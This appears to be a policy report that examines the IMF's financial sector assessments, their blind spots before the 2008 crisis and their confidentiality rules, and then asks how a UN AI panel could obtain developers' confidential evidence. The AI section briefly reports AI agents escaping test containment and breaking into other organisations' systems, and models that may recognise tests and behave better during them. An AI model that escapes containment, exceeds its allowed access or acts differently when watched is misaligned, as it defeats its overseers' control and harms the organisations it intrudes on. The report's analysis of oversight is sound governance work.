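The IMF surveyed the people involved for both recent reviews, asking about country reports in general rather than FSSAs. In 2013, 28 percent of the national officials and 60 percent of the mission chiefs approached replied. The later survey, which began in June 2023, received replies from 74 of 190 national authorities, 109 of 148 mission chiefs and 21 of 24 Executive Directors, according to the IMF's account of the consultations.

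In the later survey, 99 percent of authorities, 80 percent of mission chiefs and 79 percent of directors said the rules adequately protected staff's candour and independence. About 83 percent of mission chiefs reported no pressure from their own management to soften a message, and 74 percent reported none from governments or directors' offices.

Answers to more specific questions were less favourable. Forty-seven percent of mission chiefs said that the need to stay on good terms with the authorities could constrain a candid report, up from about 20 percent in 2013, though the wording of the question may have differed. Among the authorities, 48 percent thought political sensitivities might have led to less candid or watered-down reports. This is hard to reconcile with the 99 percent who thought the rules protected candour, unless officials believed that reports were softened before the rules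 applied. Among directors, 37 percent (seven or eight people) said that staff could feel pressure to soften a report because a government might refuse consent.

None of these groups is neutral. Mission chiefs were reporting on their own candor, directors represent governments, and most authorities did not reply. Their admissions of problems are more persuasive than their reassurances, because a mission chief, for example, has little reason to invent a constraint on his or her own honesty.

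#### Softening in advance

The 2013 review raised the opposing worry that, because governments can change so little once a report has gone to the Board, staff may avoid controversial material when writing it so that governments are less likely to refuse publication.

Publication rates cannot show whether staff have softened their reports. Suppose staff write ten blunt reports and governments publish seven. The next year, staff leave out the harshest paragraph of each, and governments publish all ten. The publication rate rises from 70 to 100 percent, and requests for deletions probably fall because there is less to delete. Transparency has improved by both of the IMF's main measures, but the public may know less. The small number of deletions in FSSAs could mean that governments accept criticism, or that staff have learned to leave out what governments would want deleted.

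The IMF's records of serious disputes give some evidence of the incentive. Between 2014 and 2022, governments and staff made 11,502 requests for changes, and 25 disagreements, one of them about an FSSA, went to management for a decision. Where management upheld staff's refusal to make a change, governments published nine reports and withheld four. Where staff agreed on other wording or management gave way, governments published all 11. These cases were few and unusually bitter. Most governments that withheld reports had not had a request rejected, so losing an argument over wording is not the usual reason for withholding. But a mission chief who wants a report published can see from these cases that compromise is safer.

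A better test would compare the confidential aide-mémoire with the FSSA that staff write afterwards. If the same criticism is regularly milder in the FSSA, staff are softening it for the Board and the public. The IMF could ask its own evaluation office to make this comparison without releasing any aide-mémoire. Outsiders can attempt it only when an aide-mémoire leaks, as Lebanon's did.

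## How good the assessments have been

The global financial crisis that began in mid-2007 severely tested the programme. Every country that had a stand-by arrangement (the IMF's standard crisis loan) in June 2009, except Seychelles, had already undergone an assessment. An assessment therefore doesn't guarantee that a country will avoid a crisis. This doesn't prove that the assessments failed, because the IMF and World Bank gave priority to vulnerable countries.

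### What the evaluations could measure

The IMF's own evaluation office carried out a broad study of the assessments in 2006. Its team examined 25 assessments in depth and talked with the authorities in most of the countries concerned. It also read the reports from later assessments, anonymously surveyed national authorities and staff, and interviewed people in financial markets. The evaluators rated features of each assessment on a four-point scale, following written guidelines on what justified each rating. For a rough comparison, they reviewed the IMF's ordinary monitoring of a few important countries that had never had an assessment.

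Larry Promisel, an outside consultant, read the FSSAs of 31 countries, 14 of which then had stand-by arrangements, and discussed them with team leaders. His review is in the background material in the IMF and World Bank's *The Financial Sector Assessment Program After Ten Years* (2009). In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office looked at everything the IMF had told its members between 2004 and mid-2007, including the findings of assessments.

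None of these studies can show what would have happened without an assessment. If a supervisor closes a weak bank on a team's advice and no crisis follows, nobody can prove that there would have been one otherwise. Promisel's sample also leans towards countries in trouble, so it is better for finding missed warnings than for counting successes. All three studies cover work done before 2010, when the IMF made assessments compulsory for the largest financial systems, so they are weaker evidence about today's reports.

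The 2006 and 2009 studies were both fairly favourable. The 2006 evaluators rated the general quality of the assessments as high but found problems in a minority of cases. National authorities thought well of the teams' expertise, especially that of the specialists, but many complained that teams had too little time to learn about the country before they arrived. A first assessment cost the two institutions an average of $668,000 in direct spending, of which the IMF paid $438,000.

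Promisel found that staff had covered the right subjects but often not in enough depth. The review records whether each FSSA dealt with four subjects that proved important in the crisis: the risk of a bank running out of cash, preparations for a crisis, ways of winding up a failing bank, and dependence on foreign funding. In the 15 reports dated up to June 2007, staff covered them in 26 of 60 possible instances (43 percent), compared with 58 of 64 (91 percent) in the 16 later reports. Staff evidently adapted quickly, but for many countries the change came too late to warn them of the crisis.

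### Four countries before their crises

#### The United States

Between 2004 and 2007, the IMF repeatedly asked the United States to undergo an assessment, and the American authorities refused. In August 2009, IMF staff were still preparing the first US assessment.

Staff continued to review the American economy through Article IV consultations. In 2005 they described the financial sector as resilient and well regulated, and in 2007 they found the main commercial and investment banks financially sound. Their first analysis of subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with poor credit records, appeared in July 2007, more than six months after the problems became visible.

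The lack of confidential data did some harm to the assessments. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that staff relied largely on the authorities' own judgment in the United States, Britain and the euro area. Staff believed that officials there had information on individual institutions that the IMF could not see, and that the IMF would not have had the resources to analyze it anyway. If staff had seen the data, they might have been more willing to disagree.

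Promisel thought it unclear, though, whether an assessment's usual methods would have caught the main problem, which lay in subprime loans and the complex securities that banks built from them. A team might still have noticed the rapid growth of mortgages on generous terms.

Britain's experience supports this doubt. In a follow-up assessment in February 2006, IMF staff noted that subprime lending was growing, the quality of banks' assets was worsening, and banks were relying more on wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from financial markets instead of depositors. They still concluded that mortgages did not appear to be a significant direct source of weakness for the banks. In September 2007, depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that depended on wholesale funding.

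Some of the best warnings did not require confidential data. By mid-2006 newspapers were covering the American housing bubble on their front pages. In August 2005 the IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, told a Federal Reserve conference that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks and cause a full-blown crisis. The IMF published the speech on its website but did not change its work programme in response.

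#### Ireland

An IMF team visited Dublin in March 2006 to update an assessment from 2000. It concluded that the outlook for the financial system was positive and that financial institutions had enough capital to absorb a range of shocks. The Irish parliament's *Report of the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis* (2016) reproduces an IMF summary that described the system as robust and named three improvements the team wanted. One was better stress testing, and the other two concerned insurers, although the crisis that followed was in the banks.

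In a passage of the FSSA that Promisel quotes, staff pointed out that Irish banks raised 30 percent of their funding from capital markets, among the highest shares in the European Union, and that such funding is less stable than deposits. Yet in the same report, staff counted the variety of the banks' wholesale funding sources as a strength. Variety protects a bank if one lender withdraws, but it is of little use if all of them withdraw together, as they did in 2008.

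The Executive Board welcomed the team's findings. According to the IMF's *Public Information Notice* on the discussion, directors expected the construction industry to shrink smoothly but noted that an abrupt correction "cannot be ruled out".

The size of the danger was visible in public data. Consultants to the Irish finance ministry reported in February 2006 that construction made up more than 19 percent of the economy and nearly 16 percent of employment. In the summer of 2007 Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, compared house prices across rich countries since 1970 and found that the biggest booms led to the biggest falls. If Ireland followed the pattern, its prices would drop by 40 to 60 percent in real terms over eight or nine years. A finance ministry official told the minister that Kelly's paper was "nothing new" and, in speaking points for the minister, advised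 against overreacting.

Irish house prices then fell by about half. The government guaranteed the main banks' debts in September 2008 and needed a rescue loan from the IMF and its European partners in 2010. Kelly, using public data, came closer to the outcome than the official reviews did. But Kelly had the advantage of writing a year after the IMF team's visit, and one accurate forecast does not show that a method is reliable.

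The confidential data also had faults. The inquiry's papers summarize letters from banks' auditors to the Irish regulator. In 2004 the auditors of one lender, identified only as "Institution X", reported that it had understated its bad loans and made errors in two official returns on its largest borrowers. Figures like these could mislead an IMF team as easily as they could a supervisor.

The assessment did have one useful result. According to the IMF's *Ireland*, the staff report on the 2006 consultation, the Irish regulator made banks hold more capital against mortgages that covered most of a home's price, in line with the team's advice. The reform was sensible, but it did not apply to loans to property developers, which later caused the banks' heaviest losses.

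#### Iceland

Iceland's banks grew from about the size of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost ten times that size. IMF staff visited in the summer of 2008 and finished an updated FSSA on August 19. They wrote that the banks' reported figures met the legal minimums and that stress tests suggested the system was resilient.

The report also contained warnings. According to the summary of the IMF's *Iceland* (2008), the banks had plenty of liquid assets but depended more than before on being able to borrow from central banks. Their capital was above the minimum but below its five-year average, and might not be enough given the state of world markets. Staff listed many other weaknesses but reassured readers that the banks were dealing with them, for instance by attracting more deposits from savers abroad. The staff mentioned only in passing that such deposits might be volatile.

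The staff report on Iceland's Article IV consultation, from the same summer, was much more alarming. It predicted a sharp slowdown and warned of severe financial strain if foreign funding remained scarce. The Board therefore received two IMF reports on Iceland that differed in tone on the most urgent question. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office blamed weak internal governance. It also noted that Iceland had gone without an IMF mission chief for about six months after the 2007 consultation, when outside analysts already considered the country's position precarious.

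The Board discussed the reports on September 10, five days before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The Central Bank of Iceland's *Financial Stability* records that nearly nine-tenths of Iceland's banking system collapsed early in October. The IMF published the two reports on December 8, according to the Central Bank's *The International Monetary Fund publishes reports on Iceland* (2008). The 89-day wait was close to the average for those years, but it meant depositors could read the warnings only after their banks had failed.

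More data would probably not have changed the team's view. The FME, Iceland's financial supervisor, ran a stress test on the banks' figures for mid-2008. Its director general, Jónas Fr. Jónsson, said that the banks' capital ratios were solid and could withstand considerable shocks. The FME had legal powers to collect information, which IMF teams lack, yet its conclusion was even more reassuring than the team's. But Icelandic banks needed to keep borrowing foreign currency, and a test of capital does not show how long they could survive if lenders refused.

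At an earlier Board discussion, one director compared Iceland to a hedge fund that borrowed abroad to buy foreign assets. Anyone who knew the size of the banks and how they funded their growth could have reached the same view.

#### Cyprus

The IMF's *Cyprus* (2009) found that the island's banks had avoided the worst effects of the global crisis. Stress tests indicated that the risk of borrowers defaulting remained high, and staff urged the authorities to finish their plans for handling a banking crisis. In its Article IV consultation, the IMF (2009) similarly reported that the banks had not needed public money and that the economy had been "relatively shielded from the crisis so far".

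These statements were accurate when staff made them. Three and a half years later, Cyprus closed its second-largest bank, imposed heavy losses on large depositors at the biggest one, and borrowed from the IMF and the euro area. The banks had lost money on loans at home and in Greece, and on Greek government bonds that lost most of their value in 2012.

The team was right about the risk from bad loans and the need for a crisis plan. But the IMF's summary of the report does not mention the banks' Greek government bonds. Few people in 2009 expected a euro-area government to default, though the IMF's evaluators had complained three years earlier that some teams avoided testing politically sensitive shocks, such as a government default. Confidential data would show how many Greek bonds each bank held, but the danger would be visible only if someone tested the effect of a Greek default.

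### Why assessments failed

The failures had five main causes. Access to confidential data would have corrected only one of them.

| Cause | Example | Could confidential data have corrected it? |
|---|---|---|
| No review | The United States before 2007 | No, because the country had not agreed to a review |
| Missing data | Risks that banks kept off their balance sheets | Yes, if the supervisor had the data |
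| Weak scenarios or models | Russia and Kazakhstan in 2008 | No |
| Softened wording | Georgia in 2007 | No |
| Ignored advice | Latvia before its crisis in 2008 | No |

#### Countries that stayed away

In 2006, about 20 to 25 percent of the countries that mattered most to the world's financial system, or had vulnerable financial systems, had not volunteered for an assessment. Others had let theirs go out of date. The 2010 rule that made assessments compulsory dealt with much of this problem.

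Since 2001 IMF staff had also run an internal "Vulnerability Exercise", which ranked emerging economies by their risk of crisis. In September 2007 it gave a medium or high rating to every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF loan. This result is less impressive if the exercise also gave high ratings to many countries that avoided a crisis. The exercise left out advanced economies. Some senior officials told the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office that this was partly because it would have been uncomfortable to tell those countries' governments that they were on the list.

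When staff later applied a new version to the advanced economies, using only data available in 2006, it rated the United States, Britain and Iceland at high risk of crisis in 2007. Staff designed this version after the crisis, so they already knew which countries it should identify. Still, the result suggests that a systematic look at ordinary economic data might have directed attention to the right countries.

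#### Data that teams lacked

Promisel found that poor data, especially on off-balance-sheet exposures, had hampered many stress tests. These exposures are commitments that a bank does not record among its assets and debts, such as a promise to support a separate company that holds mortgages. A bank can look safe in its accounts and still have to pay for that company's losses.

Better access would have helped where the supervisor had collected the missing figures, but not where the figures were unreliable. In Guatemala, for example, staff called the poor quality of information an "overarching vulnerability" that made supervision less effective. The 2006 evaluators also thought staff in some countries should have been more cautious about taking official statistics at face value.

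#### Scenarios that were too mild

Every FSSA that Promisel reviewed included a stress test, but overall the tests gave little insight into the crisis. They typically identified unpaid loans as the main risk and found that the system as a whole could cope, though a few banks would often fall short of capital.

The same data on a bank can produce a pass or a failure, depending on the scenario. In an invented example, a bank has €100 billion of property loans and €9 billion of capital, and must keep at least €4.5 billion of capital. In a mild scenario, 6 percent of the loans default and the bank loses a quarter of what it lent on them. It loses €1.5 billion (100 × 0.06 × 0.25) and passes with €7.5 billion of capital left. In a severe scenario, 20 percent of the loans default and the bank loses half of what it lent on them. It fails because it loses €10 billion, which is more than all its capital.

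Teams chose mild scenarios for two main reasons, according to the IMF and World Bank study. Some authorities feared that publishing a very harsh scenario could start a run on the banks. Assessors also found it hard to imagine how bad things could get. In the 2008 assessments of Russia and Kazakhstan, both large oil exporters, staff assumed that oil would stay at roughly $100 to $120 a barrel. It fell below $40 that December.

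Teams were also poorly placed to judge dangers from abroad. A team in one country could warn that its banks relied on foreign lenders, but it had no good way to estimate how likely those lenders were to withdraw from many countries at once. The IMF's experts on global markets could estimate this better, but teams rarely made full use of the experts' work.

Some errors came from a shared belief that modern finance had made banks safer. In February 2007 an IMF task force on how to examine financial systems cited the IMF's recent work on the United States and Iceland as examples of good practice. Staff had found the American system well positioned and the Icelandic banks' balance sheets generally sound. The task force also approved of a comparison of profits that made German banks look weak beside foreign banks. One senior official later admitted that the IMF should have treated the high profits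 of American and British banks as a warning sign.

#### Warnings that readers could miss

A warning may be weak because governments influenced its wording, but staff also buried warnings with no sign of outside pressure. Promisel found a widespread habit of saying something positive before admitting a problem. In Georgia's FSSA, staff wrote on page 10 that links between banks, insurers and securities markets might make the system more vulnerable. They did not highlight this elsewhere in the report, even in the executive summary.

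The IMF's evaluators found that assessment teams had been reasonably candid, though in cautious language, in both the confidential aide-mémoire and the FSSA. The teams' messages sometimes lost more force when staff on the country desk, who follow a country's whole economy, wrote the Article IV consultation report. Directors had both the FSSA and the consultation report but tended to discuss the consultation report. When the assessment team and the country desk disagreed, the country desk usually prevailed.

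The clearest example is the Dominican Republic, where neither the consultation report nor the Board discussion reflected key messages from the FSSA, and a banking crisis broke out less than a year after the assessment. In Switzerland in 2007, an assessment team raised concerns about the heavy borrowing and foreign exposure of the two largest banks, but staff were then more optimistic in the consultation report. In October 2008 the Swiss authorities had to rescue UBS, one of the two.

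#### Advice that governments did not take

A clearly worded assessment does not guarantee action. Promisel singled out Ukraine's May 2008 FSSA as a good example of candor, but six months later the country needed an IMF loan.

Promisel also described an unnamed country whose authorities agreed to an assessment before the crisis, at the IMF's encouragement, but then insisted on a narrow scope. Discussions were difficult, and the authorities did not carry out the recommendations, which included larger capital reserves for banks. By 2009 the country was in a serious crisis and was hurriedly adopting a law on failing banks that the assessment team had recommended. More capital might not have prevented the crisis, but it would have helped protect some of the banks.

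IMF staff had clearly warned Latvia that its economy was overheating and its banks were vulnerable, and an assessment in March 2007 supported this work. But relations deteriorated when the IMF began to focus much more on whether countries' exchange rates were at the right level. The Latvian authorities became less receptive just before the crisis, and the country needed an IMF loan in December 2008. Staff can therefore lose a government's attention over a dispute that has little to do with its banks.

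### What changed after assessments

Estonia is the strongest case for the programme in Promisel's review. Before the 2008 assessment, its authorities discussed the scope with the assessment team and proposed their own subjects, so the work concentrated on what both sides considered most important. The authorities then acted on the recommendations, which in Promisel's judgment enabled them to withstand a crisis that started in a small bank and prepared them well for other shocks.

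A comparison with neighbouring Latvia gives this account some support. In 2009 each country had to refinance foreign debts worth more than three times its official reserves, and more than 85 percent of the loans in each were in foreign currencies. Only Latvia needed an IMF loan. But Latvian lending had grown faster, Latvia's second-largest bank failed, and Estonia's government had savings to fall back on. The assessment was probably one of several causes of the different outcomes.

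Elsewhere the effects were less dramatic. The IMF's evaluators identified many countries where policies or institutions changed after an assessment, with some evidence that the assessment had contributed. The most common benefit was an expert second opinion. A finance minister who already wanted to reform the banking law, for instance, could cite the IMF's team in parliament. The evaluators found that assessments had the largest impact where the government was already committed to reform. In some advanced economies, assessments also helped officials raise subjects that had been taboo.

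The evaluators thought the conversations between the team and senior officials were often more useful than the final report. Assessments had very little effect on public debate, but they helped change the way many supervisors worked by encouraging them to consider risks to the whole financial system and to improve their methods. Other international bodies were promoting the same changes.

The evaluators also compared assessments with the conditions attached to IMF loans. These conditions had included many more financial reforms since the late 1990s. The evidence suggested that the increase reflected the state of countries' financial systems rather than whether they had been assessed. A reform that follows an assessment is therefore not necessarily a result of it.

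The same caution applies to Iceland's recovery. The IMF's *Iceland Financial System Stability Assessment* (2023) reported solid progress in restructuring the banks and reforming the financial sector since the 2008 crisis and the previous assessment. But Iceland had also adopted many European Union rules over that period, and the crisis itself had given its politicians an overwhelming reason to act.

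Follow-up on recommendations was often superficial. In later Article IV consultations, many staff ticked recommendations off a list without checking whether the underlying weakness had been fixed. The evaluators thought only a new assessment could examine progress in depth. Many teams had also given governments long lists of recommendations without saying which mattered most.

#### How markets reacted

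Many governments volunteered for an assessment partly to reassure investors. The evaluators' interviews suggested that reports had a modest influence on participants in financial markets, though credit-rating agencies used them somewhat more than others did. Reports mattered most for countries that disclosed little else. A refusal to take part or to publish was perhaps the strongest signal, since investors could take it to mean that the government had something to hide.

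These findings come from interviews, so they do not show whether publication moved bond prices or banks' borrowing costs. Reports may also have little effect because investors already know most of their contents by the time they come out.

### How to read a published FSSA

A reader cannot repeat the team's work, but a few questions help to show how much weight its conclusions can bear.

- Where did the data come from? Look for what the authorities withheld as well as what they supplied, and check the report itself, since the press release may leave this out, as China's did.
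- What did the tests cover? A test of large banks says little about small ones, and a test of capital does not show whether a bank could survive a run. Iceland's banks met their capital requirements weeks before they collapsed.
- How severe was the scenario? Compare it with real crises. Irish house prices fell by about half, so a test with a 20 percent fall leaves a serious possibility unexamined. Check too whether staff considered a government default or the sudden loss of foreign funding.
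- How old is the information? The date of the bank data matters more than the publication date. Argentina's report was 31 months old when it appeared.
- Which supporting papers are missing? Without the technical note on stress tests, readers may not be able to judge the method. The latest published grading of the country's supervisors may also be more than ten years old.
- Does the executive summary match the detailed analysis? It may omit a warning that staff gave elsewhere, as Portugal's did on house prices.

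## Who could give an AI science panel confidential evidence

Two international expert groups already assess AI for governments, but neither has a right to see unpublished evidence from developers, the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Developers hold the results of their own safety tests, incident records, and details of how they trained each model. An FSAP team can ask a supervisor for confidential information about a bank, but for AI the first difficulty is finding anyone outside the developer who has the evidence and is free to share it.

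### The two existing panels

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on non-military AI. They must produce an annual report and can add shorter briefs. They may consult outside experts informally, but the resolution gives them no right to request data and sets no rules for confidential material.

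The resolution does not forbid the panel from accepting a confidential file, and the law would protect the file fairly well. A 1946 convention makes UN documents inviolable, much as the IMF's founding treaty does for its archives. Panel members have the status of UN "experts on mission", so their papers have the same protection, and UN rules forbid them from revealing non-public information they learn through their position. But the panel has no equivalent of the FSAP's Confidentiality Protocol.

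The panel may be able to write such rules for itself. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed working principles and settled for a vague resolution. It also reports that four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms. A developer would therefore worry that its file might reach a competitor's employee. The panel could limit each file to a small working group, which the resolution allows. Funding is also a concern, since Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies the panel assessed.

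In its first report, published in July 2026 after three months' work, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share". Some methods of checking whether a model is being honest also require access to the calculations inside it, which the developers of closed models do not normally give outsiders. The report's formal list of evidence gaps mostly covers other subjects, such as AI's effects on jobs, productivity and the environment. Developers' confidential information would not fill most of those gaps, though their records of how people use chatbots would help with some.

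*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, shows how much the panel can do without confidential evidence. Between May and July that year, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped the restrictions on OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief drew on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and wider research.

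*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objected that the panel had treated the break-in mainly as a fault in the model and neglected the company's poor oversight. OpenAI holds the evidence that would help settle this. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), says the testing team noticed unusual communication between agents in May but let the training continue. Internal messages would show who knew and why they carried on, but the panel had no power to ask for them.

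The other body produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023 and published its second full edition in February 2026. This report too summarises existing research, and its writers have no legal powers. They do have useful connections. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased models, houses the secretariat, and reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on the text. But the report cites sources for its findings, so it can't easily base a finding on a document that readers aren't allowed to see.

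The UN panel and the Safety Report agree that outsiders depend on developers' goodwill. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because the panel cites the report on this point, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

### Who collects evidence from developers

Several public bodies already obtain some of what a panel would want.

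| Body or law | What it obtains | Must developers comply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Technical documents, answers to questions, reports of serious incidents | Yes, on pain of fines |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | Yes, from January 2027 |
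| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Yes, from 2028 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Access to models, often before release, and the results of its own tests | No, it relies on agreements |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The same, mainly on risks to national security | No, it relies on agreements |

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a public body a bank supervisor's powers. Under Article 91, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can require documents and answers from a developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. If the developer refuses or misleads it, the Commission can impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission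 could also restrict or recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

The Office's powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and it sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu's commentary puts the number of recipients at more than 30. The Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the Office did so because it found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient.

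The EU appointed the members of its own scientific panel in June 2026 to support enforcement of the Act. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, this panel contributed questions to the Office's requests. The Office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information for the panel's own work. No other arrangement for AI is as close to an FSAP, since independent experts decide what to ask and an authority with legal powers asks it. The UN panel has no authority with such powers to ask questions for it.

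The Act may not cover the newest models, for which an early warning would be most valuable. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's commentary argues that this could exempt unreleased models like the ones in OpenAI's tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. If the exemption applies, the Office has its weakest claim to evidence about the newest models.

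Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects trade secrets and source code. It allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. This probably does not cover a UN panel, which is not a country's regulator. The AI Office could still give the panel conclusions or totals from which nobody could extract a secret.

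#### The American states

California's SB 53 is narrower but covers developers' internal use of their models, which the EU may miss. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, which can involve unreleased models. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The law lets the state pass incident reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies, and to the federal government, but does not list foreign or international bodies. From 2027 the office must also publish an annual report on incidents with the companies' identities removed, which any panel could use.

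New York has put its AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, so the office will have colleagues who are used to handling confidential files. Illinois will require outside auditors to examine developers regularly, which the other two states do not. An audit report could be more useful to a panel than raw records, because someone has already checked it. But the first audits are more than a year away, and a developer might pay for its own audit, as companies do for their accounts.

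A US state could not easily make a formal agreement with a panel, because the Constitution forbids states to make agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress. States do sign informal memoranda with foreign governments, but a memorandum would not override a state's own secrecy rules.

#### Government testers

Britain created its institute in 2023, and the US Commerce Department gave its centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its present name and role in 2025. Neither began with a legal power to demand access, so each negotiates it with developers, who get free expert testing and some government goodwill in return.

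The testers know a great deal about a few models. They can run their own dangerous-capability tests, which a regulator reading documents cannot do. They have also shown that institutes in different countries can share confidential access to a model. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published a report. But the developer had agreed, and the two governments were close allies.

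Neither body can freely share companies' confidential information. A US federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. In Britain, the institute's agreements with developers limit what it can share, and the freedom of information law has exemptions for information supplied in confidence. A panel would normally need the developer's consent to see a test result, and the government would probably want a say too.

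#### China

China can also compel companies to disclose information. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, companies that offer such services to the public must explain their training data and algorithms to official inspectors on request, and the inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. Like the EU's law, these rules do not cover models that a company has not offered to the public. Chinese officials may hold a good deal of evidence on released models, but a panel could get it only if the government chose to share it.

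Evidence about AI now reaches public authorities by law, which was hardly true two years ago, but it is split among them. A bank's supervisor typically has the bank's whole balance sheet. For an AI developer, the EU might have the technical documents, California the incident reports and the UK the test results, and nobody is entitled to put the three together.

### Definitions, duties and numbers

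An FSAP team can compare banks because regulators have agreed internationally on what counts as capital and how to weigh risky assets. No such agreement exists for AI, and a small difference in method can change a result substantially. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. A developer that allows one attempt reports a success rate of 10 percent. Another developer tests an identical model but allows ten attempts and counts the task as completed if any of them works. It reports about 65 percent, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

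Other choices matter as much, such as which tools the model could use and whether the developer had switched off its safeguards. The tests also become less informative over time. The UN panel's first report notes that models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests, and that some models may recognise when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test could behave better during it, whereas inspecting a bank does not change how its loans perform, although its capital ratio can still be wrong, as the Irish banks' was.

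A panel could reduce this problem without any new law. It could publish a form for reporting the number of attempts, the tools, the safeguards and the exact model version, and ask every developer and testing body to use it. FSAP questionnaires do something similar. Readers could use the completed forms to see which results they can compare, though the forms would not make weak tests strong.

No form can create a duty to take part like the one in the IMF's treaty. The General Assembly's resolution on the AI panel does not oblige any country or company to answer questions, and the United States, which has the most important developers, is hostile to the panel. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). The Inquirer reported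 that an American official explained the vote by saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies".

Disclosure would also be less evenly shared than it is at the IMF. Every IMF member has banks, so a government that asks searching questions about another country's banks knows that a team will ask about its own. In AI, almost all the disclosure would fall on two countries. The UN panel's report counts 107 notable AI models in 2025, 59 from American institutions and 35 from Chinese ones. The other 191 UN members would mostly read what those two countries disclosed. This imbalance seems a more serious obstacle than the lack of a treaty, because it gives the two governments little reason to sign one.

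The panel would also need staff to read the evidence it received. An FSAP of a major financial system takes the IMF about four staff-years. The UN panel's first report lists three people who provided editing and drafting support, and nine rapporteurs from UN bodies. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General is to provide staff within existing resources. A team like this could check a regulator's summary but could not work through millions of lines of agents' logs.

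### Through governments or straight from developers

On the government route, the panel would send its questions to an authority such as the EU AI Office or the UK institute. The authority would collect the evidence, or take it from its files, and pass on as much as the law and the developer allowed. It could also run a test the panel designed and return only the result, as the Federal Reserve did for the IMF in 2020. The panel would handle few secrets, and developers would deal with officials they already know, but the authority would decide what to leave out.

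The panel could get evidence directly from a developer with only a contract between them. This could be quicker than going through governments and might produce more detail, including records that no government has thought to request. Developers have already let a few outside evaluators work inside the company. But a developer can choose the subject, end the arrangement when the findings become awkward, or refuse to take part at all. The least careful developers have the least reason to volunteer, so the panel would learn most about the more careful ones.

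The choice looks different once the rivalry between the United States and China comes into it.

| Who cooperates | Through governments | Directly from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments | Evidence from both countries, minus whatever each decides to hold back | Evidence from volunteers in both countries |
| Only one | Detailed evidence on one country's models, public evidence on the other's | Volunteers in the cooperating country, and perhaps a few in the other if their government tolerates it |
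| Neither | What the EU and other countries hold and may share | Volunteers willing to annoy their own government |

By the UN panel's count, cooperation from the United States alone would cover 55 percent of models, and cooperation from China alone would cover 33 percent. If neither took part, home-country authorities would supply evidence on only the remaining 12 percent. These figures are crude because one frontier model can matter more than a dozen lesser ones.

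The arrangement in the middle row could make a more open developer look more dangerous. Suppose an American developer and a Chinese one have each had ten serious incidents. The American developer reports all ten to the panel in confidence, while journalists uncover two of the Chinese developer's. If the panel reported this evidence faithfully, the American developer would look five times as dangerous and would probably report less the next year. The panel could reduce this problem by stating how much access it had to each developer and by refusing to rank them.

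Europe's powers make the bottom row less bleak. They depend on where a developer sells its models, so the AI Office can question American and Chinese companies without permission from the US or Chinese government. This is a little like a bank supervisor learning about a foreign bank from its local branch. A developer could avoid this by keeping a model out of the EU, but it would lose a large market.

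The other is that many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can run and test these models without permission. In September 2025 the American centre at NIST published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using weights it had downloaded. Such tests provide good evidence about what a model can do, but little about how the company trained it or what went wrong along the way, and none about models the company has kept to itself.

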